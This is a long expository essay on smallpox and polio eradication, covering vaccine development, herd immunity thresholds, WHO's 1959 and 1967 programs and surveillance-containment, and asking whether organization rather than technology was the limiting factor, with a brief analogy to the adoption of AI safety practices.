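# Smallpox and polio eradication as tests of whether organization, not technology, is the limit

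## Smallpox, polio and what it means for organization to be the limit

Smallpox and polio are viral diseases that international campaigns have set out to eradicate. The smallpox campaign succeeded, and in May 1980 the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), declared the disease eradicated. No other human disease has been eradicated. The polio campaign began in 1988 and is still running. Doctors had a polio vaccine about three decades before that campaign began, and a smallpox vaccine more than a century and a half before the campaign against smallpox. People therefore often cite the two histories as evidence that a technical solution can work and still leave a problem unsolved because nobody has organized its use. Some people who worry about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) take this as a warning about their own field.

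### The two diseases

The variola virus, which causes smallpox, infects only humans and spreads mainly between people in close contact, through droplets that a sick person coughs or sneezes out. According to Our World in Data's *Smallpox*, an infected person usually feels well for 10 to 14 days, has fever and headache for two or three more, and then breaks out in pustules over the whole body. Variola major, the severe form of the virus, killed around 30% of the people known to have it, while variola minor killed fewer than 1%. There was no treatment. Survivors were scarred for life and almost never caught the disease again, so where smallpox was always present, it struck mostly children. Donald Henderson, who directed WHO's campaign, estimated that smallpox killed 300 million people in the 20th century.

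Most of those deaths came long after a vaccine existed. In the early 1950s, 150 years after vaccination began, there were probably some 50 million cases a year, according to *The Epidemiology of Smallpox*, a chapter of WHO's history of the disease. The total has to be estimated because health services recorded only 1% to 2% of cases. Researchers estimated the unrecorded cases partly by counting people with smallpox scars. In the Nigerian city of Kano, 3.7% of children under 15 had them, from which an epidemiologist estimated about 34,500 cases over 15 years, compared with the 2,805 that officials had recorded.

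Poliovirus spreads mainly from one person's stool to another person's mouth, and less often through contaminated food or water. It multiplies in the intestine and can invade the nervous system from there, according to WHO's *Poliomyelitis (polio)*. Most of its victims are children under five. About one infection in 200 causes irreversible paralysis, usually of the legs, and the Institut Pasteur reports that 5% to 10% of paralyzed patients suffocate if they get no supportive care. In 1988 there were an estimated 350,000 cases, according to the Saudi Ministry of Health, and the virus was endemic (constantly present) in more than 125 countries. Wild virus, as distinct from strains that descend from a vaccine, is now endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan, according to WHO's *Highlights of New Wild Poliovirus and cVDPV Positives Reported Globally this Week* (2026).

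A campaign has to find a disease before it can stop it, and smallpox was much easier to find than polio. Nearly everyone who could pass on smallpox had a rash that a neighbor could recognize. About 72 in 100 people infected with polio have no visible symptoms, according to UNICEF's *Everything Parents Need to Know About Polio*, and most of the rest have something that looks like flu. There are roughly 200 infections for every paralyzed child, and infected people can shed the virus in their stool for three to six weeks or longer. Smallpox also spread slowly, with two to three weeks between one generation of cases and the next. Any attempt to credit organization for the success of the smallpox campaign, or blame it for the delay in the polio campaign, has to account for these biological differences.

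### Control, elimination and eradication

Public health officials use three words for different degrees of success against a disease. The standard definitions come from a March 1997 workshop, which Dowdle summarized in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*. *Control* means that deliberate effort has reduced a disease, such as diarrheal disease in Dowdle's example, to a locally acceptable level and must continue to keep it there. *Elimination* means zero new infections in one country or region, where measures must continue because the infection can return from outside. The Carter Center, an American charity, gives the example of polio in the Americas. *Eradication* means that deliberate effort has permanently reduced new infections to zero worldwide, after which the measures can stop.

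Dowdle's list also separates eliminating a disease from eliminating the infection that causes it. The difference hardly mattered for smallpox, but it matters a good deal for polio, because the virus can spread silently in a country where no children are paralyzed. The terms never fully settled. A year after the workshop, another group of experts proposed simpler definitions in a report published by the CDC (the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention) and predicted that the debate would continue.

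Caplan and Mamo (2024), in *The challenging concept of eradication*, object to the idea that control measures can stop once a disease is eradicated. In 1978, the year after the last natural case of smallpox, virus from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, infected two people and killed one. Laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold samples. Caplan and Mamo would therefore define eradication to include preventing the disease's return, with surveillance and an outbreak plan, both maintained indefinitely.

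Eradication is a severe standard for judging the polio campaign. Cases had fallen by about 99% by 2000, which is among the great successes of public health in controlling a disease, but the campaign missed its target of eradicating polio by that year. A vaccine that has not eradicated a disease may still have been widely used, so the claim that organization "held polio back" can only refer to the failure to eliminate the remaining cases.

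### The argument in four premises

The argument from the two diseases to AI has four premises:

1. A working smallpox vaccine existed long before eradication.
2. What changed before success was organization.
3. Polio has a working vaccine, and organization holds the campaign back.
4. AI safety is like these cases in the respects that matter.

If all four are true, AI safety methods such as testing before release, isolation during tests, monitoring and outside audit could work and still fail to protect anyone, for lack of the organization to use them. Getting developers and governments to apply the methods they have would then help more than research on new ones.

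Each premise can fail on its own. Edward Jenner vaccinated a boy in 1796, but a vaccine that works on one boy in Gloucestershire may not work in a hot country with few roads, so whether a working vaccine existed by then depends on what "working" means. The claim that organization is what changed before success is also open to doubt. King's College London's *Vaccines alone aren't enough to eradicate a virus* credits surveillance, contact tracing and public communication, but it also credits two pieces of technology, a freeze-dried vaccine that withstood heat and a two-pronged needle. If the technology and the organization both improved before the disease disappeared, the order of events doesn't show which of them mattered.

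Caplan and Mamo attribute polio's persistence to biological problems, such as hidden infections and an oral vaccine that in rare cases causes the disease, and to social ones, such as war, remote settlements, weak health systems and a loss of trust in vaccines. They think new technology has made eradication more feasible, but that polio may never end because too few people want the vaccine.

A rule that Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson published in 2008 offers one way to judge whether the comparison with AI is fair. They argued that a problem suits a technological fix only if the technology itself provides most of the causal link from problem to solution. Pielke quotes the rule with approval in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* reports the contrast they drew between vaccines and the teaching of reading.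 Once a child has received a good vaccine, protection follows without much further help from anyone. No method of teaching children to read has a similar effect. The analogy between smallpox and AI is much stronger if a safety test or a monitoring system works like a vaccine than if it works like a reading lesson, where the results depend almost entirely on who does it and how well.

### From invention to result

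"The technology existed" can mean several things, so it helps to divide the path from invention to result into four stages: the tool works, people can make it and use it in the field, someone delivers it, and the people who need it accept it.

The smallpox vaccine worked, but there were problems at every stage of its use. Vaccination within the previous five years usually prevented the disease completely. Among smallpox patients in six Indian states in 1974 and 1975, 26.5% of the unvaccinated died, compared with 6.2% of the vaccinated, and the unvaccinated had a higher death rate in every age group. Doubts about the vaccine's efficacy and safety nevertheless lasted for 150 years, as King's College London notes. The freeze-dried vaccine and the new needle helped with its use in the field. But well into the 20th century, vaccine supply was unequal around the world, and smallpox stayed endemic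 in many poorer countries. Public acceptance was a problem even in places with enough vaccine. In 1963, British doctors were still complaining of public "indifference" to routine smallpox vaccination.

Failures of delivery and failures of acceptance both leave a child without vaccine, but they need different remedies. A family that no vaccinator has visited needs a visit. More vans will not help if the family has already turned the vaccinator away three times. That family may need a different vaccinator, or a reason to trust the government that sent him.

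Use in the field is hard to classify because it depends on both technology and organization. Smallpox vaccination dates from 1796, but that was only the first stage of the solution. Chemists later found out how to dry the vaccine so that it keeps in the heat, but producing it in quantity also took factories, quality standards and money. Dowdle similarly writes that an intervention's effectiveness has "both biological and operational dimensions". He adds that good sanitation and well-developed health systems may allow one region to eliminate an infection with a tool that would not be enough elsewhere.

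### The two-way test

The claim that organization was the limit is a claim about what would have happened under different conditions, and two thought experiments can test it. In the first, the tool stays the same while the organization around it improves, including management, money, access, trust and cooperation between governments. If that would solve the problem, there is an organizational limit. In the second, the organization stays the same and the tool improves. If a better tool would solve the problem, and no achievable organization could have solved it with the old one, the limit is technical.

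Better organization and better technology may each be enough to solve the same problem. Suppose a vaccine spoils after a few days in the heat and never reaches a district in usable condition. The health ministry could buy refrigerators and cold boxes, train people to keep them running and plan faster routes. Or a laboratory could produce a version that survives a month in the heat. Either change would get usable vaccine to the district, so someone who mentions only one has chosen a remedy rather than found a cause. In practice, the two differ in cost, speed and odds of success, which the test does not measure.

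Dowdle writes that diseases experts consider impossible to eradicate may later be judged eradicable, either because research produces a new tool or because obstacles that looked important in theory can be overcome in practice.

A period in which the vaccine and the campaign improved together is poor evidence for either side. Better evidence comes from places where only one of them changed, such as a country that stopped a disease with the same vaccine that had been failing there for years.

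### The herd immunity threshold

The basic reproduction number, R0, makes the test more exact. It is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. If R0 is 4, one case leads to 4, those 4 lead to 16, and so on. Once some people are immune, some of each patient's contacts can't catch the virus. If *s* is the share of people who still can, each case leads on average to *R* = *s* × R0 new cases, the relation that Plus' *R and herd immunity* starts from.

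The infection dies out if each case produces, on average, fewer than one new case. The steps from there are short:

- If a share *p* of the population is immune, the share still susceptible is 1 − *p*, so each case infects (1 − *p*) × R0 others.
- That number must be below 1, so 1 − *p* must be below 1/R0.
- Therefore *p* must be above 1 − 1/R0.

The herd immunity threshold is 1 − 1/R0, which is 80% when R0 is 5. At that threshold, a patient who would have infected five people infects only one, because the other four are immune. Any further immunity makes the outbreak shrink.

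No vaccine protects everyone who receives it, so a campaign must vaccinate a larger share of people than the share who need to be immune. *Herd Immunity*, by Fine, Eames and Heymann, defines *E* as the share of recipients whom a vaccine protects against catching and passing on the infection. The coverage a campaign needs is then (1 − 1/R0)/*E*. For an R0 of 5 and a vaccine that protects 95% of recipients, it is 0.80/0.95, or about 84%. The paper points out that if *E* is lower than the herd immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R0, even vaccinating everyone in the country would not stop the infection. This limit is purely technical, though repeated doses can sometimes raise a weak vaccine's protection.

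The required coverage for a disease depends on how people live, because R0 does. Researchers have estimated R0 from the age at which people used to catch an infection before there was a vaccine. Suppose everyone catches it at age *A* and lives to age *L*. Then a share *A*/*L* of the population has not yet had it. If the number of cases is steady, each case produces exactly one more, so the susceptible share must equal 1/R0, and R0 is *L*/*A*. A population that lives to 60 and catches the infection at 3 has an R0 of about 20. *Population Immunity and Polio Eradication* (Fine, 2024) gives estimates for polio from about 4 in wealthy countries to 30 in poor ones, where sewage and drinking water mix more easily. The share of people who must be immune therefore runs from 75% to 97%. Fine warns against expecting precision from such figures. At an R0 of 30, a vaccine that protects 95% of recipients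 fails even at full coverage, while at an R0 of 5 the same vaccine needs only 84% coverage.

The share of people whom vaccination makes immune is coverage multiplied by *E*, where coverage represents organization and *E* represents technology. The following invented cases all have an R0 of 5 and therefore a threshold of 80%.

| Share the vaccine protects | Coverage | Immune now | Immune with full coverage | Immune with a perfect vaccine | What would suffice |
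|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 66.5% | 95% | 70% | Better organization only |
| 75% | 90% | 67.5% | 75% | 90% | A better vaccine only |
| 85% | 90% | 76.5% | 85% | 90% | Either one |
| 75% | 60% | 45% | 75% | 60% | Only both together |

Full coverage is an optimistic assumption. Fine and colleagues advise health officials to aim for 100% while knowing they will never reach it. In the case where either remedy works, a campaign with the existing vaccine would have to reach just over 94% of the population. If war or refusal prevents any campaign in that country from exceeding 92%, organization is no longer enough and the limit becomes technical, even though the vaccine hasn't changed. Two people could agree on every fact about the vaccine and still classify the country differently because they disagree about what a government there could achieve, as happens in much of the dispute over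 polio.

### Uneven mixing and missed people

The simple threshold rests on assumptions that real populations do not meet. It assumes that immunity is complete and lasting, but polio vaccines do not always make it so. It also assumes that each patient is equally likely to meet anyone and that unvaccinated people are scattered at random through the population.

People who miss vaccination tend to live near one another, because of poverty, distance or belief. Suppose that nine-tenths of a country has 95% coverage with a perfect vaccine, and that the remaining tenth, which keeps largely to itself, has 45%. The national average is 90%, above the 80% threshold for an R0 of 5. In the larger group, each case produces an average of 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 new cases, and outbreaks die out. In the smaller group, each case produces 0.55 × 5 = 2.75 new cases, and the infection spreads. A better vaccine can't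 help, because this one already protects everyone who takes it, so someone has to reach or persuade the unvaccinated 55%.

*The Epidemiology of Smallpox* reports that in 1969 and 1970 smallpox kept spreading in Indonesian communities where about 90% of people had been vaccinated, although officials had once held that 80% would be enough to stop it. The population was dense, many of the unvaccinated were children under five, and families took sick children on visits to neighbors and relatives. In Lahore, Pakistan, smallpox could persist for most of the year although 93% of residents had a vaccination scar or a history of the disease. It persisted there because of unvaccinated children under three and older people whose protection had worn off. For polio, Fine emphasizes Pakistan, where most wild virus activity has been among Pashtuns, who make up about 15% of the population.

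A campaign's own records can hide such clusters. Fine and colleagues recall a lesson from the smallpox years that vaccinators often treat the same willing people again and again while repeatedly missing others. Mass campaigns may count only the doses they give, so the total can rise without anyone new becoming immune. Fine also concludes that the simple theory no longer helps with the polio campaign's current problem. He thinks the campaign should concentrate on high coverage in every population and on surveillance good enough to catch the virus wherever it circulates.

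Uneven mixing can also help a campaign. Fine and colleagues imagine a population in which each case in a high-risk group infects five others in that group, while each case in a low-risk group infects only one. Vaccinating 80% of the high-risk group would prevent outbreaks, even if nobody else received a dose. A program that knows where an infection is spreading can therefore use far less vaccine than the national threshold implies. The smallpox campaign came to depend on this when it turned to surveillance and containment, which meant finding each outbreak quickly and vaccinating the people around it.

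## The smallpox vaccine from 1796 to 1966

The argument's first premise, that a working smallpox vaccine existed long before eradication, rests on an experiment by Edward Jenner, a country doctor. In May 1796 he took fluid from a cowpox sore on a milkmaid's hand and scratched it into the arm of an eight-year-old boy. Cowpox is a mild disease that people catch from cattle. Some weeks later Jenner inoculated the boy with matter from a smallpox patient, and the boy stayed well. Jenner later predicted that vaccination would annihilate smallpox, according to *Smallpox Vaccine and Vaccination in the Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme*, a chapter of WHO's official history, *Smallpox and its eradication*, by Fenner, Henderson and colleagues (1988).

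The cowpox and smallpox viruses are so closely related that immunity to one protects against the other. According to the chapter *Developments in Vaccination and Control Between 1900 and 1966*, immunity develops faster after vaccination than during natural smallpox, so vaccinating people who were already infected sometimes prevented the disease or made it milder. A successful vaccination, which doctors call a "take", produces a pustule by about the seventh day and then usually a permanent scar. A vaccinator who came back after a week could therefore see who was protected and who needed to be vaccinated again.

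### Growing vaccine on calves

Jenner's vaccine was a live virus, and at first doctors had no reliable way to store it. They kept it alive by arm-to-arm transfer, using fluid from one person's sore to vaccinate the next, so the supply lasted only as long as they had new people to vaccinate. Doctors also dried vaccine on threads, ivory tips or glass slides to send it over long distances. Early vaccinators believed the virus weakened as it passed through many people, so from time to time they put it back into cows to restore its strength. Arm-to-arm transfer could spread other infections, including syphilis, and many countries had outlawed the practice by the end of the 19th century.

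Growing the virus on calves removed the need to pass it from person to person. Italian producers began doing this early in the 19th century, and the practice was universal by the end of the century. Workers shaved and scratched a calf's flank, rubbed in virus, and scraped off the infected skin four or five days later. One animal could supply many people. Producers then ground the scrapings and mixed them with glycerol, which slowly killed bacteria and let them ship liquid vaccine in thin glass tubes.

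The product still contained hair, skin cells and bacteria. Smallpox vaccine was the only vaccine in which health authorities accepted contamination as unavoidable. The glycerol caused a more serious problem, because it inactivated the virus rather quickly at temperatures above freezing. This hardly mattered in a cool country with good refrigeration. Europe and North America had eliminated smallpox with liquid vaccine by the early 1950s, even though the vaccine was sometimes less potent than it should have been.

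### A vaccine that survived heat

The liquid vaccine often failed in the tropics. Health officials in Tanganyika, now part of Tanzania, complained in 1919 that even the best vaccine took in only 7% to 20% of people vaccinated for the first time. In Peru, vaccinators carried kerosene refrigerators on mules. As late as 1961, researchers in Madras reported that fresh liquid vaccine took in 27% of people they revaccinated, compared with 63% for freeze-dried vaccine.

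Some producers were successfully drying the vaccine decades before the 1950s. French scientists made a freeze-dried vaccine during the First World War, and between 1920 and 1940 the Vaccine Institute in Paris sent about 10 million doses a year to France's African colonies. In the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, a scientist named Otten dried buffalo vaccine over sulfuric acid. After more than a year at room temperature, most batches still succeeded in at least 75% of first vaccinations, and the vaccine helped eliminate smallpox from the colony in 1937. But Otten's batches varied a good deal, many were heavily contaminated, and his method was hard to scale up.

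Leslie Collier, a graduate student at the Lister Institute in England, solved these problems after the institute's director asked him in 1948 to work on a vaccine for the tropics. Collier froze the vaccine and dried it in a vacuum, where the ice turned directly into vapor. Crude vaccine gave uneven results, so he first partly purified it in a centrifuge. He also had to kill the bacteria before drying, since drying would preserve them along with the virus. The usual disinfectant, phenol, became so concentrated during freezing that it killed the virus too. Collier found that adding 5% peptone, a mixture of partly digested proteins, protected the virus.

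WHO then arranged a trial in which doctors vaccinated members of the Royal Air Force with stored samples. Collier's vaccine took in everyone after 64 weeks of storage at either 37°C or 45°C. A rival freeze-dried vaccine from Michigan took in only 10% of people after 32 weeks at 37°C. Collier's process was ready for full production by 1953.

None of these advances made protection last longer, so vaccinators had to return as people's immunity faded. In 1964 a WHO expert committee noted that a weak vaccine could work well enough for a first vaccination and still fail on revaccination. When revaccination produced no reaction, health workers often assumed the person was already immune. A more potent vaccine would make revaccination more effective, but it would not remove the need for return visits.

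### The jet injector and the two-pronged needle

The older methods of getting vaccine into the skin took skill and sometimes put people off. Many vaccinators in India and Pakistan used a rotary lancet, a small spiked disc that they turned against the skin. With potent vaccine, the lancet caused sores so severe that people often refused vaccination.

The jet injector used high pressure to force vaccine through the skin without a needle. Early models delivered it too deep for smallpox vaccine, and the only sturdy ones needed electricity. Aaron Ismach, who worked for the US Army, designed a nozzle in 1962 that placed the vaccine within the skin, and later a model powered by a foot pedal. According to *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, another chapter of the official history, an injector could vaccinate as many as 1,000 people an hour. In a 1965 trial in Brazil,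 a campaign with injectors cost a third as much as one using the usual methods. Injectors save the most work where large crowds will line up for vaccination, and they proved less useful than their supporters had hoped.

The bifurcated needle was much simpler. It holds a small drop of vaccine between two prongs and needed only a quarter of the usual dose, so 25 million standard doses could vaccinate 100 million people. Training a vaccinator took no more than 15 minutes. *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013) reports that a vaccinator could readily treat 500 people a day and that more than 95% of the vaccinations succeeded. Henderson dates the needle's use from 1966, so it could not have contributed to the national eliminations before then.

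### Countries that ended smallpox before 1967

Many countries eliminated smallpox without the new tools. The Soviet Union did so in 1936, through compulsory vaccination across a vast and varied territory. The disease was still endemic in 59 countries and territories in 1959, but in only 31 by early 1967. China, which had about 657 million people in 1959, stopped transmission around 1961. Malaysia, Thailand, Iraq, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Bolivia, Paraguay and Ecuador stopped it between 1959 and 1963.

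*Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme* states that most of the countries that made progress in these years used the liquid vaccine, had no outside resources, and in many cases had inadequate health services. This is hard to reconcile with the judgment, elsewhere in the same official history, that liquid vaccine was "totally unsatisfactory" for tropical countries. Part of the explanation may be that some of these countries have cool regions, where liquid vaccine keeps better. Repeated vaccination may also have helped. If a poor vaccine takes in only 40% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, three attempts leave 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, of people unprotected. The calculation doesn't hold if heat has killed the whole batch, because then every attempt fails. Otherwise, a government that can keep sending vaccinators back can make up for much of the vaccine's weakness.

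The governments that succeeded had all made a special effort to vaccinate people, even where ordinary health services were poor, but some ran their campaigns better than others. Malaysia and Thailand carried out intensive and well-executed campaigns, while countries in western Asia showed what the chapter calls "varying degrees of diligence". Transmission also stopped in Djibouti and Somalia without any special program, probably because their populations were small and widely scattered.

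Former French colonies in Africa provide the best evidence that the vaccine itself mattered. The Central African Republic, Congo and Gabon, which had France's freeze-dried vaccine, appear to have been free of smallpox by 1956. In thinly populated African countries, a heat-stable vaccine often stopped transmission even where coverage was patchy and case tracking was poor. The comparison with the rest of Africa is imperfect because the French-speaking countries may also have differed in their health services. Several in West Africa later pooled their preventive services.

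All three of those countries had epidemics again in 1961 and 1962, and smallpox was endemic again in Indonesia by 1959, two decades after Otten's vaccine had helped to eliminate it there. A country that had eliminated smallpox still needed its neighbors to do the same, and no international body was making sure that they did.

### WHO's first program, 1959 to 1966

In 1959 the World Health Assembly adopted a Soviet proposal to eradicate smallpox worldwide. The plan was for each country to vaccinate or revaccinate at least 80% of its population within four or five years. WHO estimated that vaccinating all 977 million people in the endemic areas it counted, which excluded China, would cost $97.7 million, or 10 cents per person. National governments were to run the campaigns and pay most of the cost.

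WHO itself contributed little. Together with its regional organization for the Americas, it spent between about $76,000 and $188,000 a year on smallpox from 1960 to 1965, apart from donated vaccine and equipment. Even the highest figure was about 1% of what the full plan would have cost each year over five years. For several years, WHO's only full-time smallpox employees were one doctor and a secretary, while the malaria division at headquarters had 28 professional staff. When the doctor left in 1963, WHO gave his duties to someone who worked on smallpox part-time. By 1966, WHO had sent full-time advisers to only five countries, with a combined population of under 40 million.

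Few governments made up for this. WHO counted 44 endemic countries in 1963, of which 14 were running eradication programs, 22 had programs only on paper and 8 had done nothing. In 1960, a WHO conference had urged endemic countries to run their campaigns at the same time so that they would not keep reinfecting one another. Brazil and many African countries did not start campaigns, as Cohen (2019) recounts in *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a review of what malaria programs could learn from smallpox.

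Vaccine was also in short supply. In 1963, India's mass campaign was short 50 to 100 million doses a year, even after a Soviet gift of about 100 million. WHO appealed for help, and 15 countries pledged about 15 million doses. Twenty months later, WHO had accepted 6.6 million of them. Samples from four countries, including France, had failed WHO's tests, and others were still awaiting results. Testing commonly took 6 to 18 months, partly because the laboratory waited until it had enough samples to make a round of tests worthwhile.

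Most of the vaccine that countries used never went through those tests. When WHO surveyed producers of freeze-dried vaccine in 1967, 59 laboratories replied. Only 31 reported that their last three batches all met the standard for potency, and only 16 reported that all three were still potent enough after four weeks at 37°C. These were the laboratories' own results, so the true figures may have been worse. Henderson thought perhaps 80% or more of the vaccine intended for the program in 1967 was seriously substandard. Packaging wasted some of the good vaccine. Large containers were cheaper to fill, and most held 100 doses or more, but freeze-dried vaccine begins to lose its potency once it is mixed with liquid. A vaccinator in a small village might use a few doses and have to throw the rest away.

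The program also tracked vaccinations when it should have tracked cases. In parts of India, the number of reported vaccinations exceeded 80% of the population, but smallpox kept spreading. Assessors there had already found that many vaccinations had failed, that vaccinators had treated the same people repeatedly and that some reports were false. WHO's expert committee nevertheless concluded in 1964 that the 80% target was too low and raised it to 100%. This made the goal look even less realistic to WHO's director-general, Marcolino Candau, who had worked in Brazil and thought even 80% was impossible in the Amazon. The committee proposed no system for reporting cases and gave little weight to containing outbreaks. The Soviet report of 1958 had suggested that finding and isolating cases promptly would speed up eradication, but the resolutions that followed left this out.

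It is hard to say how much the program achieved. Reported cases did not fall between 1959 and 1963, but countries reported so few of their cases that this is weak evidence. The fall from 59 endemic countries to 31 is better evidence of progress, though not of WHO's success. At least nine of the countries that eliminated smallpox were already close to stopping transmission when the program began, and WHO did not confirm China's elimination until a team visited in 1978. The number of people living in endemic countries fell only because of China. Without China, it was about 1.08 billion in both 1959 and 1967, because population growth where smallpox remained offset the eliminations elsewhere.

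The program is a flawed test of how a good vaccine performs under weak organization, because much of the vaccine was bad. But that was largely a result of weak organization too. Collier's process had been available since the mid-1950s, and WHO had set standards for the vaccine by 1959, but the program lacked the money, trained staff and independent testing to make laboratories meet them. Henderson and Isao Arita, who helped write the official history, may have had reason to judge the program harshly, since they ran the campaign that replaced it. Even so, its staff of one doctor and a secretary is hard to defend.

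WHO's malaria campaign in the same years was nearly the opposite experiment. It had 500 to 600 international specialists, and the world spent more than $2.5 billion on it between 1957 and 1975. The campaign relied mainly on spraying houses with the insecticide DDT, and it failed to eradicate malaria. The official history concludes that malaria disproved the idea that once a highly effective measure exists, the only problem left is applying it correctly. The smallpox staff therefore promoted research throughout their campaign.

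### How long the world waited for each

One argument that the world was mainly waiting for a better vaccine is that eradication has to succeed everywhere, including in the hottest and poorest places. Before 1953, laboratories could not reliably make a heat-stable vaccine in large quantities. On this view, the world spent 157 of the 170 years from 1796 to 1966 waiting for technology. Henderson leaned this way. He considered a potent, heat-stable vaccine and a better way of giving it even more important to the later success than surveillance and containment.

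The case for organization begins with the Soviet Union and China, which together had a large share of the world's people and ended smallpox without waiting for a global supply of Collier's vaccine. A second argument is that the vaccine arrived late partly because of a failure of organization. An improved method of freeze-drying biological material was published in 1909, and France was shipping freeze-dried vaccine to Africa by 1920. Collier developed his vaccine within about five years of being asked. If governments had wanted a vaccine for the tropics badly enough in the 1920s, they might have had one well before 1953. This is plausible but hard to prove, since Collier relied on a centrifugal freeze-dryer that engineers had developed to preserve blood plasma during the Second World War.

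The 170 years divide best into three periods. Until 1919, no vaccine could survive the journey to much of the tropics, so no achievable organization could have eradicated smallpox. The period from 1919 to 1953 is open to dispute, because a usable dried vaccine existed but only a few producers could make it. From 1953 to 1966, organization was the main limit. In 1953, the year Collier's process was ready for full production, WHO's first director-general proposed a global campaign against smallpox at about $131,000 a year. Delegates called the problem too vast and complicated, and two years later they chose to eradicate malaria instead.

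## How the Intensified Program ended smallpox, 1967 to 1980

The argument's second premise is that organization is what changed before smallpox disappeared. WHO started a new campaign, the Intensified Program, in January 1967, and the last natural case occurred in October 1977. The timing fits the premise, but the vaccine also improved in those years. The most useful evidence comes from places where health workers already had good vaccine but kept failing to stop smallpox until they changed how they used it.

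### The position in 1967

Smallpox was endemic in 31 countries and territories when the program began. Countries reported 131,776 cases in 1967, one of the highest totals in a decade, according to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, part of WHO's official history. Staff had assumed that about one case in 20 was reported, but fieldwork soon suggested one in 100. That would put the true number near 13 million, within the estimate of 10 to 15 million in *Smallpox eradication*, a paper from the campaign's last years.

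The World Health Assembly gave the program $2.4 million a year. Henderson and Klepac recount that delegates debated for three days and passed the plan by two votes. The smallpox unit in Geneva had ten people, including four doctors and four secretaries. According to *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967-1980*, WHO never had more than 150 professional staff on smallpox in any year, although national campaigns at times employed up to 150,000 people. WHO had no power to make a country start a campaign or follow its advice.

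Under the plan, countries would use tested freeze-dried vaccine to vaccinate at least 80% of the people in every area, and they would build a system to find cases and contain outbreaks. WHO's planners chose 80% because they thought a well-run campaign could reach it, but they had no calculation showing that it would stop the virus. The plan differed most from the earlier program in how it checked results. Soon after each vaccination campaign, independent teams were to visit a sample of people, count the vaccinated and confirm that at least 95% of first vaccinations had taken. The final measure of success was the number of smallpox cases.

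WHO gave priority to Brazil and Indonesia. Both were far enough from other infected countries to stay free of smallpox once they had eliminated it, and success there would release money for Africa and southern Asia.

### How surveillance and containment worked

In the program's first years, containment was fairly simple. A team isolated the patient, vaccinated the household and some neighbors, and moved on. The method became much stricter in India in 1974 and then in other countries. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* describes the later version, which went roughly as follows:

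1. Health centers reported cases every week, and search workers went from village to village with a picture of a child who had smallpox, asking whether anyone had seen a similar rash.
2. A team visited each suspected outbreak, confirmed the disease, and worked out when each patient had fallen ill and who had infected them.
3. The patient stayed at home. Guards watched the only open door day and night, vaccinated all visitors, and brought food, water and firewood.
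4. The team drew a map of the village, painted a number on each house and listed the residents by name.
5. Vaccinators worked through the list and stayed overnight to reach people who were away during the day. Other teams searched and vaccinated from house to house for 8 to 10 kilometers around.
6. One vaccinator remained in the village until 42 days after the last patient fell ill. A supervising team then searched the area again before it took the outbreak off the active list.

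Teams listed people before vaccinating them because this made it harder for families to hide anyone. They also learned from experience to isolate patients at home. Hospitals often put smallpox patients in wards with other patients and let visitors come and go, so program staff began calling them "smallpox transmission hospitals".

The method worked because only patients with a rash passed on the virus, so a team that found them all had found every source of infection. Smallpox also spread slowly, and vaccination soon after exposure still protected people, so a team that arrived after the first case could prevent the next ones. The same approach cannot work for polio, because people without symptoms can spread it.

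Containment was also easier where many people were already immune. Suppose R0 is 5 and 60% of a village is immune. Each case would infect 0.4 × 5, or 2, other people, and a team could end the outbreak by preventing just over half of those infections. If nobody were immune, each case would infect five others, and the team would have to prevent more than 80% of the infections. Mass vaccination therefore made containment easier. Some people wanted to stop it and put all the money into surveillance. Henderson argues against them in Healio (2013), a medical news publication, partly on the ground that many nations had eliminated smallpox before the 1967 campaign.

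### Eastern Nigeria and other early tests

The first support for containment came from eastern Nigeria, where William Foege, an American missionary doctor with CDC training, was working in 1966 and 1967. His work became part of an American program in 18 countries of western and central Africa. He and local staff investigated and contained outbreaks. According to Healio, they found that smallpox was much less contagious than many people believed and that limited measures could quickly stop reported outbreaks. Studies in Pakistan, India and Brazil later supported these findings. A tribute to Henderson, *Donald Ainslie (D. A.) Henderson, MD, MPH (1928–2016) Smallpox Eradication*, credits Foege with showing that the strategy was "vastly better than indiscriminate mass vaccination".

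Foege's work in eastern Nigeria was a response to outbreaks, not a controlled trial, so on its own it can't separate the effect of containment from the effects of earlier vaccination and past infection. The region also soon became the center of Nigeria's civil war, which made it hard to follow up the result.

The figures for western and central Africa suggest that both mass vaccination and containment mattered. By the end of 1968, teams had vaccinated 62 million people there, almost 60% of the population. Six of the ten countries that still had smallpox stopped transmission that year. Special surveillance and containment programs began in many countries only in September, so mass vaccination must deserve a good part of the credit. But 60% is well short of the 80% target, and in the simple model it is enough only if R0 is below 2.5. Either smallpox spread slowly in the region, as Foege's work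 suggested, or containment and existing immunity made up the difference. The region, home to more than 100 million people, was free of smallpox after Nigeria's last cases in May 1970.

Stronger evidence for containment comes from southern Asia. In East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, mass vaccination was far behind schedule in 1969. The territory was crowded and had almost 66 million people, yet it eliminated smallpox in 1970 after a brief surveillance and containment campaign, which surprised WHO. A year later, the western Indian state of Gujarat, which had been reporting 10% of the world's cases, stopped transmission within a year by the same method. Epidemics broke out in neighboring states that were slow to start good programs. Gujarat and its neighbors were in the same country, so a difference in vaccine is unlikely to explain their different results.

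Some African countries are evidence against the view that organization, not technology, was the limit. According to Henderson and Klepac, Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox with potent, heat-stable vaccine before they could set up the new strategy of surveillance and containment. Brazil, however, had its last cases in 1971 although many batches of its vaccine failed the international standard for stability. The vaccine worked as long as health workers kept it cold.

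### Whether the strategy was a discovery

If surveillance and containment was a technical discovery, its success is weaker evidence that organization had been the limit. Foege's team learned that the virus spread less easily than experts thought, which nobody could have learned by managing the old program more diligently.

But the basic idea was much older. Sharma, Sharma and Singh (2024), in *Etymologia*, trace it to proposals in the 1790s for isolating smallpox cases and to the English town of Leicester, which adopted prompt notification, isolation and quarantine in 1877. WHO's plan of May 1966 included surveillance and containment before Foege had any results from eastern Nigeria.

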